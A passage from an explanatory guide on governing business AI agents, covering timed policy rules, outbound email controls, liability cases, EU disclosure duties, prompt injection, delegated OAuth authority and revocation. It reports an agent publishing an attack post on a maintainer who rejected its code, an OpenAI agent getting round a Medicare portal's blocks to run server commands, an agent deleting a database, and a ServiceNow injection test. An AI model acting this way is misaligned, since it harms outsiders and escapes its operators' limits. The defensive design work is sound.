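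The queue should put urgent and unusual requests first and group the routine ones. Before releasing a payment, the harness should check that the invoice is still unpaid, because a supplier that received no answer on Saturday may have sent a second copy. The usual hourly caps should still apply on Monday morning. Otherwise, a mistake that the queue held back all weekend could take effect hundreds of times in a minute.

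### Rules based on the clock

A gateway can enforce a time-based rule such as "no payments between 6 pm and 8 am", but working hours are harder to define in software than they seem.

Amazon's gateway uses only Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so AWS's *時間型政策支援* ("Time-based policy support") tells customers to convert their local hours. Its example business-hours rule allows refunds from 9 am to 5 pm UTC, seven days a week. In New York, that is 4 am to noon in winter and 5 am to 1 pm in summer. The page lists no function for checking the day of the week or public holidays.

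Even a correct conversion from local time to UTC becomes wrong when the clocks change. A German company that wants to allow payments from 9 am to 5 pm has to write the rule as 8 am to 4 pm UTC in winter. If nobody edits the rule in spring, the agent can make payments until 6 pm local time, when staff may have left.

A different error occurs in time zones where working hours cross midnight UTC. In Sydney's winter, for example, 9 am to 5 pm is 11 pm to 7 am UTC. If someone puts those hours into AWS's example, the rule requires a time that is both after 11 pm and before 7 am on the same UTC day, which is impossible. A "permit" rule with this condition would never allow a payment, and a "forbid" rule would never block one. The second failure is worse because nobody would notice it until something went wrong.

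Turnkey, which provides systems for signing cryptocurrency transactions, offers rules based on local time zones and days of the week. According to Turnkey's *Time-based policies*, each period starts at the set local time even when the clocks change, but its length is fixed. An eight-hour period that starts at 10 pm in New York normally ends at 6 am, but it ends at 7 am on the night the clocks go forward and at 5 am on the night they go back. A ban on overnight payments would therefore end an hour early once a year.

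A timed prohibition in Turnkey has no effect outside its hours, so the other rules must be strict enough by themselves. The Turnkey page also doesn't describe a holiday calendar. It is safer to permit payments only during specific hours and to keep a list of holidays on which they are refused as well.

Even then, the clock rule doesn't account for the finance manager being ill. A credential that a person has to renew handles illness, holidays and clock changes without a calendar, so it is probably the better main control. The clock rule can be a backup in case someone renews the credential out of habit.

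### When waiting does more harm

Banning agents from all work at night would prevent some mistakes but could make emergencies worse. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) reports that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that controls user accounts and permissions at many companies. An attacker who breaks in with a stolen account at 10 pm could reach it by about 1.30 am. If a security agent can't suspend the account until 8 am, the attacker has most of the night to use it.

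Acting quickly can also do damage. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist who has built security agents for a large retailer, told Goldman that a wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an attacker in. But staff can restore a wrongly suspended account in the morning, whereas they can't undo a data theft. That favours letting the agent suspend up to a set number of accounts at night and alert someone each time.

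Repairs need a similar comparison. Suppose an outage costs €2,000 an hour and nobody can work on it for ten hours. Suppose also that restarting the system fixes it immediately nine times out of ten and otherwise causes another €5,000 of damage. Letting the agent restart it saves €17,500 on average (0.9 × €20,000 − 0.1 × €5,000). If an on-call engineer could fix the fault within half an hour, the average saving would be only €400, and many companies would prefer to wait for the engineer.

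Urgency does not justify every repair. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a fault when it deleted the database. A company can list in advance the repairs an agent may make alone, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous version of a program, and leave out anything that deletes data or moves money. A separate monitoring system should decide whether there is an emergency, because an agent that could declare one itself could obtain the wider permissions whenever it mistook an ordinary problem for an emergency.

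## Contact with people and organisations outside the company

Under the overnight rules, the invoice agent can only draft emails to suppliers when someone is on call, although it can still make small payments. Emails are restricted more tightly, even though they move no money, because a company can cap payments in advance but has no similar way to limit the harm an email could do.

An email to someone outside the company is irreversible, and it may commit the company to a price or disclose confidential data. The recipient never agreed to the company's controls. Employees can learn to doubt an odd message from the agent and know whom to ask about it, but a supplier's clerk sees only a message from the company's address and may reasonably act on it.

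### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to its code. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions, and because he had set the task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping".

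The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reproduces the operator's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's email. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its messages about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it went out. The agent's personality file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone.

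Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote or prompted it.

The agent soon published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its blog rather than his account. Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and withdrew the article. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account then went inactive.

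### When software makes a promise

A company is easier to find than an anonymous operator, and a court can hold it to what its software tells people. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), but it comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but did not get it.

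Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

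The tribunal based its ruling on *negligent misrepresentation*, a careless false statement that causes financial loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. It therefore did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada cited its contract terms but did not submit them as evidence, so a company that submitted its terms might fare better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

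A later case went the other way because the person who received the AI's statement had not relied on it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement ChatGPT made about him to a journalist. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and did not believe the statement. A supplier who receives a specific price from a customer's own email address is much closer to Moffatt's position, and a footer warning that AI can make mistakes would probably not protect the company much.

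Software can also make a contract. In the US, the main rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Where both sides have agreed to deal electronically, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or what terms resulted. If the carton supplier offers to send the missing twenty at $24.80 each and the invoice agent replies, "Yes, please do," the company may well have agreed to buy $496 of cartons.

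The act lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program cancel the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, follow instructions to return or destroy anything received, and not have benefited from it. This rule doesn't cover mistakes made by a company's agent. If the invoice agent accepts 2,000 cartons instead of 20, the company has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps most when the other side knew about the error or should have noticed it.

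In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged coins at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that the trades were binding. It considered what the programmer who had set the prices knew, and found that he had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas no programmer chooses the words of a language model's email, so it is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine.

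### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not postpone this duty.

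Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?* explains that the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI covers agents that email or phone people for a business, and that the notice must also identify the business. People must receive the notice by the first interaction, in a form they can't easily overlook. No notice is needed where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines. For example, an online helpdesk chatbot doesn't qualify if users may mistake it for a person.

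A "provider" is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A company that builds its own invoice agent may therefore be a provider. A company that rents an agent should check that its own email templates don't remove the vendor's notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, no notice is necessary where the AI only assists a human representative who delivers the final response. This seems to cover a draft that a clerk reads and sends. It is less clear whether it covers 300 drafts that a clerk sends unread with one click.

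Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes.

For the invoice agent, one short paragraph at the top of each email would be enough:

> This message comes from the automated accounts assistant of [company]. To reach a person, write to [address] or call [number].

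### Incoming text that steers the agent

Prompt injection is possible because the supplier's reply goes into the same prompt as the company's instructions. Anyone who can write to an address that the agent reads can attempt it without a password. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in emails and documents, which makes such attacks less likely to work but does not rule them out.

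If an outsider plants an instruction in text the agent reads, the possible damage depends on what else the agent has. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can be made to leak private data. Removing any one of them prevents this, though a planted instruction may still corrupt the work of an agent that can't send anything out.

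In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw in Copilot that had all three parts. Researchers at Aim Security had found that a single email could make Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft knew of no affected customers. The data left in a web request rather than an email, so a company listing its outgoing channels should include every tool that can contact an outside address.

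The invoice agent is designed to have all three parts: it can look up every supplier's prices, read suppliers' emails, and reply. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, warns about similar weaknesses in AI systems: excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards.

One way to keep instructions in a supplier's email from reaching the agent is to read the email in two stages. First, a model with no tools and no access to company records reads the email and fills in a form with the invoice number, amount and account number. Ordinary code then checks the form and passes only those fields to the agent. An instruction can't get through a field that accepts only digits. If the supplier asks a question that doesn't fit the form, a person answers it.

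This method stops instructions but does not catch false information. A fraudster's account number still fits the required format, so the company needs to check separately that the number is correct.

### Controls on outgoing messages

If MJ Rathbun's operator had allowed the agent only to save drafts, and had read them, the attack on Shambaugh might not have been published. The invoice agent should also save its emails as drafts, which a separate program checks and sends.

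The program that sends the agent's emails should take each recipient from the company's supplier record, which the agent must not be able to edit. It should ignore any address supplied by the model or the incoming email, including those in the copy fields. This prevents an injected instruction from making the agent send data to a stranger, but the agent could still send one approved supplier another's price list.

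Message caps need to limit both the number of emails to each recipient and the number of different recipients. A limit of three emails per supplier per day would stop two automated systems from answering each other all night. A limit of 40 suppliers per night would contain the damage if an agent misread a rule and began telling every supplier that its invoice was invalid. The rule language that InfoQ describes can count distinct values as well as calls, so a gateway could enforce both limits.

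Templates are the best protection against accidental promises. The model chooses a template, such as a query about a short delivery, and ordinary code inserts the quantities from the company's records. Prices, payment dates and admissions of fault should appear only in templates. A person should review any free text before it is sent. A filter could also block free text that contains an amount, but it would miss "we'll take the rest on the same terms", which has no number and may still be an acceptance. The templates can also state that only the purchasing department can place orders, which would make it harder for a supplier to argue that it reasonably relied on anything else.

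A company can also have its gateway check an agent's earlier calls and block outside contact if the agent has read confidential data. Applied literally, this rule would stop the invoice agent from emailing any supplier, because even a supplier's own prices are confidential. A more workable rule would stop the agent from emailing a supplier after opening any other supplier's records in the same session. This rule fails if the agent keeps notes between sessions, because the notes can carry confidential data into a later session. The log of past calls also needs protection, because it may contain the same data.

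Finally, every message should include contact details that reach a person, not the agent. Shambaugh could not complain to the agent's operator, who was unknown until they chose to come forward. A supplier who receives a strange email about its invoice should be able to phone somebody who can stop the agent from sending another.

### A supplier emails new bank details

With these controls in place on the Friday evening, the agent would have used a template to send its question about the missing twenty cartons to the supplier's recorded address. Fraudsters sometimes break into a supplier's mailbox and join an existing conversation, so the reply with the new account number could still have come from the supplier's genuine address. The sender's address is therefore weak evidence that the supplier wrote the reply.

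1. Code compares the account number with the supplier record, finds that they differ, and puts the invoice on hold. The agent can't change the record or lift the hold.
2. The sending program acknowledges the request with a template stating that a person will confirm the change by phone and that payment will wait. The message contains neither the old account number nor the phone number that staff will call.
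3. On Monday, a clerk phones a number that was on file before the email arrived, and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. If the clerk read it out instead, a busy person might simply say yes.
4. If the numbers match, one employee enters the change and another approves it. The first payment to the new account then needs its own approval.
5. If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the clerk keeps the email as evidence and warns the supplier that someone may have broken into its mailbox.

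An incoming call from "the supplier" can't replace the third step, calling the supplier on the number already on record, because the caller could be the fraudster. That step also fails if the fraudster got a false phone number into the record months earlier, so changes to contact details need similar care. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer to check the payee's name against the account number before a transfer. This catches many wrong accounts, but not one that a fraudster has opened in a convincingly similar name.

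The procedure delays the payment by a weekend and takes a few minutes of a clerk's time. Genuine suppliers may be annoyed, but most would want their other customers to follow the same procedure.

### The Medicare breach and the duty to notify

An agent can also affect outsiders without writing to anyone. In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

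OpenAI later explained that the agent had used the public reporting interface to run commands on the server. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. A list of approved websites would probably not have prevented this, because the portal was a sensible place to look for health statistics.

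The notification went badly on both sides, as documents tabled in parliament show. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public |
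| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

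Existing law did not fit the case well. Australia's scheme for notifying data breaches covers personal information, which the agent apparently never reached. It also places the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, not on the one whose software took it. A duty to notify also does not guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator. Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to report 117 of them.

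ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any law. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise AI companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. The review also suggested a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. HeadTopics adds that companies reporting on time should get some protection from penalties,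 but the government has not yet set the reporting deadline.

These plans are for AI developers, but a company that only uses an agent may already have duties of its own. Suppose the invoice agent emails a self-employed supplier's bank details to another supplier in the EU. The EU's data protection regulation normally gives the company 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Its contracts may set shorter deadlines for telling the supplier.

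The company should prepare a contact list before launch, because seventy-two hours is little time to work out whom to tell. It should send the first notice as soon as it has good evidence that the agent accessed or disclosed something it shouldn't have, even if the investigation is unfinished. The notice should state what happened and when, which data or systems were involved, what remains unknown, and who can answer questions. Someone should also phone a named security contact. Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, so a call at 2.42 am would probably have reached an analyst.

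## Passing authority from one agent to another

Before a company can tell a supplier what went wrong, it has to know which agent acted and who authorised it. That is easy when one invoice agent does everything, but harder when agents pass work to each other, because the agent that sends a payment may not be the one that decided to make it.

### Three kinds of handoff

An agent can call another agent and wait for the result, transfer the whole task, or deal with an agent that belongs to another company. A sensible division of responsibility would be:

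| Arrangement | Example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Call and wait | The invoice agent asks the exceptions agent about a missing delivery record, then continues | The manager in charge of the invoice agent, which still decides what to do with the answer |
| Transfer | The invoice agent passes on a disputed invoice and starts the next one | The manager in charge of the exceptions agent, once it has accepted the task |
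| Another company's agent | The invoice agent asks the carton supplier's agent for a corrected invoice | Each company for its own agent, subject to their contract |

A transferred task can get lost if the second agent never picks it up, so the first agent's manager should stay responsible until the second agent's harness records that the agent has accepted the task. The handoff doesn't change the company's obligations to outsiders, such as its duty to pay a supplier whose invoice was lost by either agent.

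It is less clear how a court would divide a loss caused by miscommunication between two companies' agents. The companies' contract should state which agent messages are binding and who pays for mistakes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites Tomašev and colleagues' argument that delegation transforms authority as well as routing work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation as a kind of contract in which a person gives an agent certain powers and the agent may pass on some of them, perhaps with a condition such as "only in the EU". It differs from a paper contract in that software keeps checking whether the agent still has the authority to act.

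### The confused deputy

Suppose the company decides that an agent that reads outsiders' emails should not be able to move money. It removes the invoice agent's permission to pay and sets up a separate payments agent. The gateway now accepts payment requests only from the payments agent.

On the Friday evening, the invoice agent receives the email with the new account number. It can't make payments itself, so it asks the payments agent to send $11,904 to the account ending 4402 and adds that it has checked the details. The payments agent is allowed to pay any supplier, and this request looks like all the others. It calls the gateway, which confirms that the payments agent has permission to pay, and the money goes to an account that nobody verified.

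Security engineers call a program in the payments agent's position a *confused deputy*. It has more authority than the program making the request, and it uses that authority without checking what that program is allowed to do. The invoice agent has lost its permission to pay, but it can still get almost anything paid by sending the payments agent a request. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that looks for another route after a refusal may find an agent with wider permissions.

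A gateway rule that compares every account number with the supplier record would have stopped this payment because it applies to every caller, whereas a rule that checks only the caller's permissions would have let it through.

### The ServiceNow case

Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated the problem in Now Assist, the AI agents of the business software company ServiceNow. The Hacker News (2025) covered his findings in November.

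In an account for AppOmni, Costello describes testing two ready-made agents. One summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He set up a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's, and used it to open a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the software brought in the second agent, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into Costello's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

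By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place into one team and let them find each other. The company confirmed to Costello that it had intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. The attack was a researcher's test, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. It relied on settings rather than a software bug, so customers have to change the settings to protect themselves. Costello recommends that a person confirm each use of a powerful tool, and that companies separate agents into teams by task so that a harmless agent can't call on a powerful one.

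The agents in the test ran with the administrator's permissions. Checking the user's permissions would not have helped, because the administrator was allowed to read both tickets. The permissions were too wide for the task, since summarising one ticket does not require access to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly argues that an agent given a "summarize" subtask should not inherit permission to change anything.

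### Delegated authority, step by step

Companies can narrow permissions at a handoff with OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another.

Suppose the carton supplier has confirmed its new account by phone, staff have updated the supplier record, and a manager has approved the payment. The authority then passes from the manager to the bank's system like this:

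1. **The user's grant.** The finance manager logs in and allows the invoice agent to request payment of matched invoices, but only to accounts in the supplier record. The *authorisation server*, the program that issues tokens, gives the agent's harness a token for this.
2. **A token that names both.** The token identifies the manager, who gave the authority, and the invoice agent, which is using it. Jones and colleagues call this *delegation*. Under *impersonation*, the token would name only the manager, and the payment system couldn't distinguish the agent from the manager.
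3. **A narrower token for the second agent.** The invoice agent sends the payments agent its request and its token. The payments agent exchanges that token for a new one that permits a single payment of $11,904 through the gateway. In one of the standard's examples, the new token is valid for one minute.
4. **The check at the tool.** The gateway checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this gateway, and that the payment is within its limits. It also checks that the payments agent has its own permission to pay.
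5. **Revocation.** If the manager withdraws the grant, the server issues no more tokens under it and should cancel those it has already issued.

A payment now needs two permissions, held by separate agents. The invoice agent can request a payment but has no access to the bank. The payments agent has that access but can't choose whom to pay. The manager's grant would not have covered the account ending 4402 on the Friday evening, because that account was not yet in the supplier record.

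A simplified version of the payments agent's token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "payment-gateway",
  "limits": { "invoice": "cartons", "amount": 11904, "account": "...4402" }
}
```

The first line identifies the manager. The outer `act` ("actor") identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed on the task. The `aud` line ("audience") names the system that should accept the token. Token exchange has only a general field for permissions, so the company itself would have to define the limits in the last line.

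### What token exchange does not guarantee

The standard allows the server to issue a narrower token but doesn't require it to. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that a system can record a chain of delegation without narrowing the authority passed along it. For example, a company could have a perfect record of three agents that all held the manager's full permissions. The server therefore needs a rule that it never issues a wider token than the one it receives. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter system that treats any request to widen authority as malformed.

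The gateway also can't base its decision on earlier agents in the chain. The standard requires it to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat the earlier names as information. If someone discovers that the invoice agent is faulty, the gateway can't refuse a payment just because the token lists that agent as an earlier actor. The new token's limits must include any restriction on the invoice agent.

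The earlier names in the chain are still useful for working out who was responsible. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, say every log entry should include the agent, the person or system it acted for, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related calls. An investigator could then reconstruct the whole chain.

Kasselman and colleagues also warn against passing a token along unchanged, because someone who finds it in a log file could use it for a different transaction or a larger amount. For calls inside a service, they recommend *transaction tokens*, each of which works for only one transaction and becomes useless if anyone changes that transaction's details. They also require companies to keep all credentials away from the model, so the harness has to exchange the tokens.

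The procedure begins with a person logging in, but nobody logs in when an invoice arrives on a Friday evening. The agent then has to either use a grant the manager gave earlier or get a token in its own name. A token in the agent's name doesn't identify a person, so the company should record elsewhere which manager is responsible for it.

### Standards for agents

Several people have proposed additions to OAuth through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegation across different types of token. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new record of the delegation chain because the existing one leaves out the limits applied at each handoff. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad,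 Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve the chain, which differ in how much they disclose. All three began as individual drafts, which anyone can submit.

The work by Kasselman and colleagues is further along. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group is working on the text, not that the IETF has approved it. The July version mostly explains how to combine existing standards.

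Researchers broadly agree that systems should preserve the chain of delegation, narrow authority at each handoff, tie it to a task and keep evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this agreement comes from a small number of early sources. Nobody has settled how to describe a task's limits precisely enough for software and clearly enough for the person who approves them.

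### What the Agent2Agent protocol covers

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different vendors and companies exchange tasks. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. An agent publishes an *agent card*, which describes its skills, address and how to log in. Another agent sends the first agent a message and usually gets back a task with an identifier and a status. Neither agent has to reveal its plans, memory or tools.

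The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves many decisions about authority to the companies that use it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains:

| Matter | What A2A specifies | What companies have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A standard card, which its publisher can sign | Whether they trust the publisher |
| Access | The receiving agent must check permission for every operation | Which rules the check applies |
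| Requests | The format of messages and results | How a request names the exact operation it needs |
| Missing permission | An agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation | What the answer permits, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| Cancellation | An agent can ask another to cancel a task | What to do if the cancellation fails |

A signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but a fraudster can sign a card too. Ghumare (2026) also warns, in *A2A v1.0*, published by the foundation that hosts the protocol, that a card's descriptions can carry a prompt injection, because they go into the prompt of the agent that reads the card. A company could avoid much of this risk by letting its agents contact only partners on an approved list.

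A2A requests are hard to control because they have no field for the requested operation. If the invoice agent asks a supplier's agent to "sort out the carton invoice", a gateway has no operation to check against its rules, and the receiving agent has to work out what the request means. AGNTCY suggests that the sender declare the operation in a structured field. The declaration should only restrict the request, because otherwise an agent could gain authority just by claiming it.

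### What should travel with the task

The exceptions agent originally received only a short note about the carton invoice. The harness should send a fixed record with every handoff, and fill it in from the company's systems so that it doesn't depend on the model's summary:

| Item | For the carton payment | What the next agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay the supplier for 480 cartons | Use it to understand the task |
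| Limits | One payment of $11,904 to the account on record | Keep or tighten them |
| Remaining budget | $11,904, set aside for this payment | Spend no more than this |
| Deadline | Monday at 5 pm | Keep it or bring it forward |
| Idempotency key | The key saved for this payment | Reuse it unchanged |
| Approvals | A reference to the manager's decision | Look it up in the approval system |

An agent that passes on authority needs to state the limits on that authority as well as its purpose, because a purpose such as "keep the supplier happy" could justify almost any payment. AGNTCY notes that a written objective helps a person judge a request, but that no system further down the chain can check a call against it.

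No handoff may widen any of the limits, including those on tools, recipients and data. The payments agent may have wider permissions for other work, but it must not use them for this task.

A budget is harder to pass on than a limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two agents can hold the same narrow permission even though only one of them may use the remaining budget. Suppose $12,000 remains of the company's overnight cap, and the invoice agent gives each of two payments agents a token for up to $12,000. Neither token permits more than the original, but together they allow $24,000 in payments.

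The company could split the money between the agents in advance, for example into $7,000 and $5,000. That works even when the agents can't reach a central system, but one agent may run short while the other has money left over. The company could instead keep a single balance and reserve the amount before each payment. This suits the invoice process better because all the payments already go through one gateway.

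### Whether an approval covers the second agent

Suppose the manager approves the $11,904 payment at the invoice agent's request, and the invoice agent hands the payment to the payments agent. Letting the approval carry over may not be safe, even though the supplier receives the same money whichever agent sends it, because the manager may have relied on controls that apply only to the invoice agent. If each agent had its own copy of the approval, both might pay the supplier.

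Under the A2A protocol, an agent that obtains permission during a pause in a task must not assume that the permission covers later messages, even about the same task, unless the company, the issuer of the permission or an extension to the protocol provides for this.

For the invoice process, an approval should cover the payments agent only if it names that agent, the payment is unchanged, and both agents rely on the same single-use record. The approval screen can show that the payments agent will send the money, so the manager doesn't have to approve the payment twice. A general instruction to "deal with the carton invoice" should not authorise either agent to pay. If the second agent belongs to another company, the manager should make a new decision, because the handoff itself may disclose data.

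The payments agent also needs a way to verify the approval, so a note such as "approved by finance" is not enough. Kasselman and colleagues hold that a click in an agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation until the authorisation server turns it into a grant that other systems can check.

An approval can't give the second agent a permission it lacks. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which an agent may act only if it has permission, the action fits the task's limits, enough budget remains, and the company's policy or a person allows it. Zhang's tests found no unauthorised actions and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases each, but Zhang also developed the system.

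### Long chains and circular handoffs

Narrowing the authority passed at each handoff limits what each agent can do, but not how many agents become involved. If every agent can pass work to three others, two rounds of handoffs can involve 12 more agents (3 + 9), and four rounds can involve 120 (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). With that many agents, finding the cause of one wrong payment could take days.

*AgentCap* allows a handoff only if a rule names both types of agent, and each rule sets a maximum depth. The company could let the invoice agent hand tasks to the exceptions agent and the payments agent, but let neither pass tasks on.

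These rules also prevent one kind of circular handoff, because the exceptions agent can return an answer to the invoice agent but can't create a task for it. Without the rules, the exceptions agent might fail to resolve a case and send it back as a new task. The invoice agent would find the same problem and hand it over again, and the two could repeat this all weekend.

The invoice agent could still submit the same case repeatedly. The harness should count handoffs for each invoice and refer the case to a person if nothing has changed since the last handoff. It should keep the count in the invoice's record, because a count attached to the task would reset with every new task.

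### Stopping every agent downstream

Suppose the on-call person shuts down the invoice agent at 6.55 pm, after it has asked the payments agent to make ten payments. The payments agent is a separate program, so it carries on. An A2A cancellation may not stop the payments, because the protocol doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

Revoking the invoice agent's token may not stop the payments either. Token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so the payments agent's tokens stay valid until they expire, unless the company has arranged otherwise. If they last an hour, payments could continue until almost 7.55 pm.

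*xChk* (2026) describes *cascading revocation*, in which deleting an agent also revokes every agent below it and their keys. *AgentCap* checks every link in the chain each time it verifies a token, without relying on earlier results, and the call fails if any link is no longer valid. For payments, this check is worth the extra time, and the gateway should refuse to pay if it can't complete the check. Short token lifetimes limit the damage if either method fails.

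The on-call person may want to stop payments before anyone knows whether the agent is at fault. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. The company could therefore freeze all payments that began with the invoice agent and later lift the freeze without reissuing every permission.

Some agents work for several others. If the payments agent also reimburses employees' expenses, a problem with the invoice agent should not stop the reimbursements. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can cut one link while keeping a shared agent available if another valid path leads to it. Once the link to the invoice agent is cut, the payments agent must not be able to finish the carton payment with authority it received for expenses. A separate token for each task prevents this, provided the gateway checks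 each token's limits.

A stop also has to stay in effect after a restart. If someone restores an agent from a saved copy, the copy may include permissions that the company has since revoked. In Zhang's system, later revocations override the saved permissions.

A company has less control over another company's agent than over its own. It can block that agent from its systems and ask for a cancellation, but it can't stop the agent from using authority that the agent's owner gave it. The contract should therefore name someone at the other company who can stop the agent at any hour.

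## Information lost and errors spread in handoffs

A handoff can transfer exactly the right authority and still lose something the first agent knew. On the Friday evening, the invoice agent's history contains the new account number and the fact that nobody has confirmed it. Suppose the company has no rule that compares account numbers with the supplier record, so only the agents' judgement protects the payment. Three short notes are enough for it to go wrong:

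| Written by | Text |
|---|---|
| The invoice agent, in its own history | "Supplier emailed a new account, 4402. Bank details unconfirmed." |
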